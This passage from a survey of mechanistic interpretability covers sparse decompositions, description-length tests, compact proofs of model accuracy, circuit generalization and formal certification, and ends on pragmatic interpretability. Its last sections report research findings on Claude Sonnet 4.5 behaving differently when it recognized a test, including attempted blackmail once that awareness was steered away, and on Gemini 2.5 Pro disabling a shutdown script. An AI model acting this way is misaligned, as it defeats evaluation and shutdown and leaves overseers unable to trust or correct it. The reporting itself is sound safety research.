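In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads responded partly to any name and partly to features for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from what these heads could detect at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed. This suggests that some heads act as backups, like those in the name circuit.

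They also studied a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. But they couldn't determine how the model recognized the right year, because error nodes interrupted the path they were tracing.

The number of possible paths through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand. The SAE encoders also no longer correspond to weights in a replacement model. The new graphs therefore explain more of what the original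 model does, but they don't describe a replacement model that could run in its place. The chess study uses trainable substitutes for attention layers, but Kamath and colleagues found that with such layers, errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graph.

### Training against harmful ablations

Ameisen and colleagues hoped that later methods would optimize for mechanistic faithfulness directly, and Bushnaq and colleagues attempt this. Their subcomponents, plus a small remainder, add up exactly to the model's own weights, so the parts have the same mathematical form as the original. Bushnaq and colleagues also want the output to stay the same under every combination of full and partial removals of the unimportant parts, because removing them all at once can hide parts that matter. Two parts that cancel each other out could both look unimportant when removed together, even though removing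 either one alone changes the output.

Checking every combination is impossible, so during training an optimizer searches for the removals that do the most damage, and the decomposition is trained to withstand them, with partial success. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original's using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after an attack with 20 optimization steps, and the model's text was still not entirely nonsensical. It was 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, when the output had collapsed. They don't consider complete robustness desirable, but the result shows that a decomposition with a loss close to the original's can still depend heavily on parts it labels unimportant.

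They also compared their method with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of the same model. For a given number of active parts, their method increased the loss less, under each of three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained their method to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer. When they gave all the methods the same objectives, their method no longer led consistently, although it still did better on tests that differed from its training. At least part of the original advantage therefore came from a training objective that was closer to the test.

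## Description length and proof as tests of understanding

A copy of a neural network recovers 100% of the original's performance, on any input and against any baseline, but explains nothing. The same is true of a lookup table that lists the network's output for every possible input. Researchers usually rule out such cases by adding a separate requirement, such as sparsity or minimality. Tests based on description length and proof include this requirement in the score, which favors explanations that are short as well as accurate.

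### The case for compression

A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder after division by 59 has 3,481 possible inputs. A table of 3,481 answers and the one-line rule both describe its behavior perfectly, but only the rule lets a person work out an answer that is missing from the table.

A short description is also hard to find by luck. Fewer than 1 in 500 long strings of bits have a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, and the proportion roughly halves with each further bit saved. If an explanation reproduces thousands of bits of a network's activity from a few hundred, it has almost certainly captured a real regularity.

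Description length also formally measures how specific a hypothesis is. The Redwood team lacked such a measure when they compared hypotheses by causal scrubbing. Minimality helps only a little, because a complicated part counts the same as a simple one.

The standard way to combine length and accuracy is a two-part code. If $E$ is an explanation and $X$ is what it explains, such as a network's activations, the total cost in bits is

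$$L(E) + L(X \mid E).$$

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the explanation that minimizes the combined length of the explanation and the corrections needed to recover $X$ exactly from it. A copy of the weights needs no corrections but is very long. "The network processes text" is very short, but the corrections would have to supply everything else.

### A worked example

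Suppose a researcher wants to send a colleague a network's activations at one layer. Each activation is a vector of 768 numbers, so sending it at 8 bits per number takes 6,144 bits.

The researcher could instead use an SAE with a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 20 are active on a typical input. Since $16{,}384 = 2^{14}$, identifying a feature takes 14 bits, and recording its strength takes another 8. Describing the 20 active features therefore takes $20 \times 22 = 440$ bits.

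The colleague also needs the dictionary, which has 768 numbers for each feature and takes up about 100.7 million bits. Using it saves 5,704 bits per activation, so sending the raw numbers takes fewer bits unless there are more than roughly 17,600 activations.

This calculation leaves out reconstruction error. To recover the activations exactly, the colleague also needs the difference between each activation and the SAE's version of it. If the errors are typically a quarter the size of the original numbers, each error takes about 6 bits at the same precision, 2 fewer than the original number, which adds 4,608 bits per activation. The total is then 5,048 bits per activation and the saving falls to 1,096, so it takes about 92,000 activations to save as many bits as the dictionary takes up.

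The alternative is to set a limit on the error and compare only explanations that stay within it. The corrections then add nothing to the description length, but the result depends on the limit.

### Choosing a dictionary by its length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the second approach to decide how large an SAE's dictionary should be. Ordinary SAE training rewards having few active features, and a larger dictionary nearly always allows fewer. In the extreme, the dictionary is a lookup table with one entry for every activation in the dataset, and only one feature is active at a time.

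If $L_0$ features are active on average, $D$ is the size of the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits per feature strength, an activation costs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A larger dictionary reduces $L_0$ but makes each feature more expensive to identify, so the cheapest size is somewhere in the middle. The procedure for finding it has four steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the reconstruction error, or for the increase in the model's loss.
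2. Train SAEs with various dictionary sizes and sparsities that meet it.
3. Round each SAE's feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Calculate the average number of bits needed to send each SAE's features, and choose the SAE with the lowest total.

The researchers call the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the shortest description length an MDL-SAE (minimal description length SAE). They leave the dictionary out of the total because its description length is fixed, while that of the activations grows with the dataset.

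The paper illustrates the formula by comparing three ways of describing an activation in GPT-2 small. A published SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits. Sending the raw activation at 7 bits per number needs 5,376 bits. For a lookup table with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip. Identifying an entry takes 1,999 bits and its strength takes 7, which the formula adds to get 2,006, whereas the published figure is their product.

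With the corrected figure, the lookup table's description is much shorter than the raw activation's and only somewhat longer than the SAE's. It also reproduces the activation exactly, while the SAE captures 93% of the variance. By the worked example's rough estimate, the SAE's features take 1,405 bits to describe and save about 1,470 bits of corrections, a net saving of only about 65 bits. The lookup table is ruled out by its dictionary, which would have about $10^{602}$ entries. The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe this dictionary, and that number isn't fixed, because covering longer texts takes more entries.

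The experiment by Ayonrinde and colleagues is more convincing. They trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries learned dots and fragments, and very large ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that can be part of several digits. The researchers judged this by looking at samples of features. People already knew that digits consist of strokes, but the method found this sensible answer without that information as an input.

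They also use description length to decide when a feature should split into several. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active on 10% of inputs. An SAE can represent them separately, or it can have three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". With three features, one is active instead of two when A and B occur together, so a sparsity penalty always favors three. Three features give a shorter description only if A and B occur together often. If A and B are independent, two features take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, three features take 0.69 bits.

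Researchers have applied the same principle to a network's weights, in a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition.

### Compositional interpretability

An SAE's description length covers activations at one place in a network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) extends description length to explanations of whole networks, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. The paper includes a small worked example but no experiments on trained networks.

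A compositional interpretation separates a model into its syntax, a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and its semantics, the function that each box carries out. It uses two mappings into terms a person can understand, one that explains each part of the diagram and one that explains each function. The two mappings must agree, so if a researcher labels a box "detects repeated names", a separate examination of the function inside the box must show that it does detect them.

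An interpretation is compositionally faithful if a person could rebuild the function of every box from that box's explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. This rules out descriptions like "a mathematical function", which is true of every box but too vague to rebuild any of them from. The standard is also stricter than requiring only the final output to match, because each rebuilt box has to match too.

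Among faithful interpretations, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. They divide its length into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_f L(f)}_{L_{\text{rep}}} \;+\; L_{\text{int}}.$$

The representation cost $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function $f$ in each box. The interpretation cost $L_{\text{int}}$ is the number of bits needed to translate those functions into human terms, and it depends on the reader.

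In the worked example, a linear classifier takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its color. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16. Describing the model as a single box takes 2,096 bits. A diagram with separate boxes for animal and color takes 1,824 bits, but the color box still receives a signal from the animal side. The model doesn't need that connection, and removing it shortens the description to 1,744 bits. The shortest of the three diagrams also shows the two tasks separately.

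The main result is a parsimony criterion. Suppose a researcher redraws a model $M$ as $M'$, with the same overall function and a lower representation cost. The explanation as a whole gets shorter if and only if

$$L_{\text{rep}}(M) - L_{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L_{\text{int}}(M') - L_{\text{int}}(M).$$

In words, the bits saved on the diagram must at least equal any extra difficulty in interpreting it. This follows directly from the definition of $L$, so it is useful only for making the trade-off explicit. Researchers can't use it to determine which side is larger in a real case, because nobody has a good way to measure $L_{\text{int}}$.

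The paper also proves that compression always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. But this condition assumes the connection between shortness and interpretability that one would like to establish. Gauderis and colleagues support the assumption with an explicit conjecture that the regularities a model uses to perform well are mostly ones people can understand.

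### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof offers a way to measure length without writing the explanation in a special code. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{accuracy of the model on } x\big] \ge b.$$

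The proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the program's output never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing $b$ by the true accuracy.

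Proving that a network's accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, while finding its exact accuracy by running it on every possible input takes an enormous amount of computation. Between these extremes, a researcher can use an explanation to skip some of the work. If the explanation implies that a part of the network hardly matters, the program that computes the bound need not calculate what that part does on each input, only how much harm it could do at worst. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing replaces an unexplained activation with a random one, but a proof has to allow for the most damaging one.

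This makes proof the most demanding of the standards and the least vulnerable to false explanations. Several false hypotheses passed causal scrubbing because their errors canceled out or because the swaps happened to help. In a proof, a false explanation can weaken the bound, but the bound will still be true.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

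The explanation is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers, and it outputs a copy of whatever it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The strongest pattern in the matrix that determines attention reflects the size of the number being attended to, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies they tried, with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over the 151 models.

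| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention error | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

Brute force checks all 16.8 million sequences and uses no explanation at all.

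The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the sequence 10, 50, 20, 30, the program checks sequences made only of 50, 30 and 10, and others made only of 50, 30 and 20. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, because the original is a mixture of them. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

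The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention increases with size. The program groups all the numbers that are far enough below the maximum and uses the worst case for the group, instead of checking each number separately. This loses much more accuracy, but a trick recovers some of it. Suppose the program needs the smallest value of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, and trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too much computation. Minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately may use a different $y$ in each, which can make the result too low. When $g$ depends mostly on $y$, the program can move the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first term and minimize only the small remainder separately. This doubles the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

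In the last two rows, the program replaces the attention matrix with its strongest patterns and bounds what is left over. For a model of this size, these proofs need no fewer operations than the simpler sub-cubic one, and their advantage would appear only in larger models. So which proof counts as shorter can depend on whether a researcher compares the number of operations or how that number grows with model size.

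The method also works for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, brute force would need about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

More accurate explanations also tended to give better bounds. The attention matrix is closer to a single pattern in some of the 151 models than in others, so an explanation that mentions only this pattern is more accurate for those models. Among proofs that relied on the pattern, guarantees tended to be higher for the same models, but the relationship was loose, with closeness to the pattern accounting for at most 41% of the variation. This is evidence that a bound's tightness reflects the accuracy of the explanation and not just the skill of the person writing the proof.

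The proofs also exposed a gap in the explanation that the head copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues could not use this explanation to shorten that part of the proof. They found no way to verify the copying with less computation than multiplying out the matrices and checking the result. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the model copies 64 different numbers through a vector of only 32 dimensions.

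### Small errors that add up

The greatest obstacle is the part of a network that looks like noise. After removing the main patterns from one model's attention matrix, Gross and colleagues were left with a product of four matrices with no visible structure. They needed to know how much this product could change the attention one number receives relative to another.

The noise was actually at most 1.85. On the same scale, the useful signal changes by about 7 from one number to the next, so the noise is harmless. But finding this limit requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid. Methods that need less computation gave much larger limits. Multiplying the maximum stretching factors of the four matrices gave 43. An even quicker method, based on the overall size of each matrix, gave 2,732, several times the signal's total change from 0 to 63. A cleverer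 method gave 97, which is small enough to avoid a worthless bound but still contributes to the drop from 61% to 28% in the table.

The limits are so large because a proof has to allow for all the errors adding up in the same direction. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum will typically be around 10 in size, but it could be 100, and a proof based only on their sizes has to use 100. Each additional matrix or layer widens this gap.

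Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, or at least none a person could understand, for why such errors don't build up. If so, a correct account of a network's mechanism could still produce a worthless bound, so a loose bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. A tight bound from a short proof is still strong evidence for one.

### How a network adds on a circle

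The same approach exposed a larger gap in one of the field's best-known explanations, Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 analysis of a small transformer that does modular addition. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied related models that add numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at 59.

In both cases, the network places the numbers around a circle. It represents the number $a$ by the point $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$ for a handful of values of $k$. Each $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$, where $p$ is the number at which the addition wraps around (59 in the models that Yip and colleagues studied). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network gives each possible answer $c$ a logit based on $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Using several values of $k$ widens the gap between the correct answer's logit and the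 others.

Researchers have described two ways for the network to add the angles. In the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found, the MLP multiplies the coordinates of the two points. In the "pizza" algorithm, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found later in 2023, the network first averages the two points. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

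which lies in the direction of half the sum. The MLP then doubles the angle. This works badly when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the center and the signal is weak.

Neither account explained how the MLP doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues ran it on every input to confirm that it does, so in terms of description length, this part of the explanation was still a lookup table.

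Yip and colleagues opened it up. They found that each neuron in the MLP works mainly with one value of $k$ and has its own angle $\varphi_i$, and that these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The neuron's effect on the output depends on an angle almost exactly twice as large. The sum over neurons is then close to an integral that can be solved exactly:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

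The right-hand side is the logit the network has to compute. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The neuron's angle determines where the rectangle's height is measured, and the neuron's weights determine the rectangle's width.

This explanation also makes a short proof possible. The main part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so it can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. Adding up the largest possible discrepancies takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. For the most closely studied model, the proof bounds the relative error below 0.48 to 0.70, depending on $k$, while the actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. The proof shows that the integral is a real approximation of what the MLP does, but the bound is more than ten times too loose and doesn't guarantee the model's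 accuracy.

The account mostly held for other models. Yip and colleagues trained 151, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main value of $k$ for input and output. Across those 100, the measured errors were below 0.1 in 82% of cases, and the median proven bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a simple bound that didn't use the integral.

They also explained why a researcher who looked only at the logits would have chosen the wrong algorithm. These were supposed to be pizza models, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their logits, against 86% for the pizza formula. This happens because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main value of $k$, which adds a signal that helps most when the two points are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

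### What length leaves out

The most basic objection is that an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in. In the example of the animal classifier, each box or wire took 16 bits to describe. If each took 75 bits, the undivided box would have the shortest description, and the method would select the least informative diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. These measures include the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

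Part of the answer is to choose one code before comparing explanations and use it for all of them. Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another also adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little when an explanation saves millions of bits. But many proposed circuits are small enough for the choice of code to decide which explanation is shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the field still has no agreed measure of simplicity.

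A short explanation may also be impossible for a person to understand. Compressing a file of weights, for example, makes it shorter but less readable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require both a short description and features that a person can understand each on its own. Gauderis and colleagues include a separate interpretation cost for the same reason.

Proofs have this problem too. Gross and colleagues remark that their proof uses only the fact that one pattern dominates the attention matrix. It does not use the fact that the pattern increases with the size of the number, so nothing would lead an automated search for short proofs to report that fact, even though it is the most informative part of the explanation for a person.

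Finally, proofs have worked only for very small networks. The models in the first study had one attention head and no MLP, and Yip and colleagues added a single MLP layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a gold standard but say nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. Gross and colleagues reply that the main difficulty is understanding large models, which every approach faces. This reply is only partly convincing, because unstructured errors can ruin a bound even when the explanation is right.

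### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments, which estimate what will typically happen. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project. Its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in a 2022 paper on what they call the presumption of independence. A heuristic argument treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and the estimate changes when someone finds one.

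The noise in the attention matrix shows how much difference this could make. The overall size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the four noise matrices, multiplying the sizes gives 1,932, which is the worst case for the size of their product. If the matrices are unrelated, each multiplication should reduce the size by a factor of about $\sqrt{32}$, because they share 32 dimensions. With three multiplications, the estimate is

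$$\frac{1{,}932}{32^{3/2}} \approx 11.$$

The actual size is about 12. The estimate is nearly right and takes no more work than the worst-case bound, which is about 160 times too large.

However, the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. If the four matrices had been aligned, the true size could have been far above 11, and the calculation would not have revealed it. Researchers who rely on heuristic arguments therefore have to search for hidden relationships between the parts, much as causal scrubbing needs an adversary to look for correlations that a hypothesis omits.

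## Whether the explanation holds for new inputs and practical tasks

The scores described so far, from scrubbed losses to description lengths, measure how well an explanation fits a network, usually on data chosen by the people who built the explanation. Some researchers regard all of these scores as proxies. They judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the network will do in cases that weren't used to build the explanation, or whether it lets people do something they couldn't do otherwise.

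### The case for predictions and tasks

An internal score has no natural passing mark, so whether a recovered share of 86% is high enough depends on what the explanation is for. But if an explanation implies that a model will get certain new sentences wrong, anyone can check by running the intact model on those sentences and counting the errors. The explanation's makers can't have tuned it to these results because they had not yet seen them.

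Practical tasks also let researchers compare very different methods. Researchers can use a faithfulness score to compare two circuits, but not to compare a circuit with a well-chosen prompt. They can, however, test both as ways to stop a model from lying and measure which works better.

Buck Shlegeris came to favor practical tests after his work on causal scrubbing, when he decided he didn't know what its percentages meant. Even when a score is hard to interpret, researchers can still try using the explanation and see what happens. Shlegeris also took part in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the field's value. One side advised researchers to prioritize immediately useful work, probably including work outside mechanistic interpretability.

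### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind on their own circuit. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, then repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a bottle of milk to". As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead.

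| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would confuse the model. The result also tests two rules that gave the same answer for every original sentence. If the model output the name that is not the subject of the last clause, the extra mention of Mary would make no difference. If it dropped every name that occurs twice, it would have no name left and should do little better than chance. Errors rose, but the model still preferred the correct name more than three quarters of the time, so neither rule is quite right. The explanation predicted that errors would rise but not by how much.

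Wang and colleagues concede that the new sentences are so simple that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. They had no comparison group of people looking for weaknesses without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behavior their analysis did not cover.

### A circuit that does better than the model

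Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on two sets of 200 prompts like these. Prompts in the first set mention Mary twice and John twice. Prompts in the second mention Mary three times, so a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would give the wrong answer. The researchers measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

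| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Correct name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's performance drops as the correct name is repeated, but the circuit's performance barely drops, even though the algorithm the circuit supposedly carries out should fail on these prompts.

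The cause is that researchers run a circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition get their information only from the position of the second "John". Wang and colleagues left out paths from other positions because they had little effect on the original sentences, where no other name occurs twice. The ablation therefore also removes the path from the second "Mary". The remaining repetition signal is only about John, so the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary". In effect, the researcher has already marked the wrong name by specifying the position of its second mention.

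Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after their label for that position, and it doesn't happen in the intact model. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends to the second "John" more than twice as much as to the second "Mary" in the circuit, but about equally to both in the intact model. Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the intact model, which may explain why the model still usually gets the answer right.

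To find out what the model itself does, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the extra mentions of Mary. This added 10 edges to the original 110 for the first set of prompts and 20 for the second. The enlarged circuits had logit differences of 1.621 and 0.974, or about 77% and 79% of the model's. Both circuits use the same 26 heads as the original, and the researchers found no others with comparable effects when they searched the rest of the model. When both names are repeated, the model does better if Mary comes first. Nainani and colleagues trace this to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appears first, but they leave the details to later work.

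The paper concludes that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, since the test could have shown the model using entirely different heads but did not. The three-step algorithm generalizes less well. Removing every repeated name describes what happens well when only one name is repeated, but with two repeated names, the model seems to weigh competing signals.

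The study also shows that a test on new inputs can mislead if it checks only whether the circuit answers correctly. The explanation would have passed such a test perfectly. The test should compare the circuit's answers with the model's own, including the model's mistakes.

### Guarantees over a whole region of inputs

However many new prompts a researcher tries, the explanation might fail on the next one. For small networks with continuous inputs, such as images, researchers can check whether an explanation holds for every input in a region at once. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using software for proving properties of neural networks.

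Their first guarantee concerns changes to the input. Let $M(z)$ be the model's output on an image $z$, and let $C_a(z)$ be the circuit's output when the rest of the network is fixed at activations $a$. Given some reference images $x_j$, the circuit is input-robust if

$$|C_a(z) - M(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of some } x_j.$$

Here "within $\epsilon$" means that no input value differs by more than $\epsilon$. The classification experiments compare the logits for the correct class. To prove the bound, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. The software then calculates how far apart the two outputs can get.

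The second guarantee concerns ablation. The image stays fixed, but the parts of the model outside the circuit may take any activations they would have on some image in the region. The circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within $\delta$ of the model's for all of these activations, so the result no longer depends on one choice of replacement value.

Hadad and colleagues found circuits by going through the network and removing each component the circuit did not need. In the ordinary version, they checked the output only on the reference images. In the certified version, they removed a component only if the software could still prove the first guarantee.

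| Network's task | Components in the network | Average size, ordinary circuits | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Average size, certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Aircraft position on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

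All the certified circuits are robust by construction. Most of the ordinary circuits were not robust, although they were only slightly smaller. Certification took about 10 minutes for a digit circuit and 50 minutes for an object circuit, while the ordinary versions took less than a second.

The regions are small, though. Hadad and colleagues fitted each circuit to three images, and for digits they let each input value change by at most 0.01. When they raised this to 0.05, certified circuits needed an average of 28.75 of the network's 31 neurons, so they barely simplified it. Another person's handwritten 7 would normally lie outside the region. The guarantee also covers only agreement between the circuit's outputs and the network's, so it would still hold if a researcher described every neuron in the circuit wrongly.

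*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also distinguishes several kinds of minimality. A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful, and locally minimal if this is true of every component.

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

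The output is the XOR ($\oplus$) of all six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The matching pairs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

- The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5\}$ is quasi-minimal, because it fails without $v_1$. But the other four parts contribute nothing overall.
- The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is locally minimal, because removing any one part changes the output. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which does the whole job.

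The second circuit would also satisfy Wang and colleagues' criterion of minimality, since removing any single part makes a difference. For a network with 72 components, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 checks, while finding a locally minimal one through repeated passes can take up to 2,628.

A stronger guarantee is that removing any group of components would break the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass provides this guarantee if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness lacks this property. For instance, adding negative name movers can move a circuit's score away from the model's. The property does hold when a researcher certifies both guarantees together and lets the ablated parts vary over a region at least as wide as the inputs. But the proof also assumes that any mixture of activations from different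 inputs could occur on a single input, which is a strong assumption for a real network.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Proofs of this kind are out of reach for large language models, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has stopped aiming for anything close to a complete explanation of them. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, attributes the change to disappointing progress toward full reverse engineering. The team now starts from a safety goal, chooses a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress toward it, and tries the simplest methods first. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarizes Nanda's position as the view that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

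The team's main example is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It found designs that recovered more of the model's performance for a given number of active features, but it couldn't say how much the improvement mattered. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular use. The team says it learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

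Google DeepMind allows understanding as a goal. In one task it recommends, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Google DeepMind also accepts simpler evidence, as long as the prediction being tested isn't only about interpretability concepts. For example, a claim that a feature "represents" a model's awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than a finding that steering the model with a certain vector changes how often it attempts blackmail.

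### Competition from simple methods

The team's favorite case is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior and measured a rate of 0%. But the model often recognized that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic therefore used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, as it runs. When they subtracted a vector associated with awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

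The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, despite years of work on them and the hope that they would find cleaner directions. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also uses the case to argue for simple methods. The comparison is fair in that both methods were used for the same task, but it covers only one behavior in one model. It also does not test whether the SAE features were accurate, since an accurate feature may still steer the model poorly.

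The steering result also needs caution, because subtracting a vector can have side effects. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not cause the blackmail. A researcher who counted only those mentions would have rated all these vectors equally successful.

In another case, the Google DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They stopped there without examining the model's internals. Changing the behavior therefore didn't require a mechanistic explanation, though this doesn't show that one would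 have been worse.

Google DeepMind still considers SAEs useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. For example, SAEs helped reveal that models have features for whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. When researchers already have a clear question, the team thinks a purpose-built dataset usually works better.

### The defense of full reverse engineering

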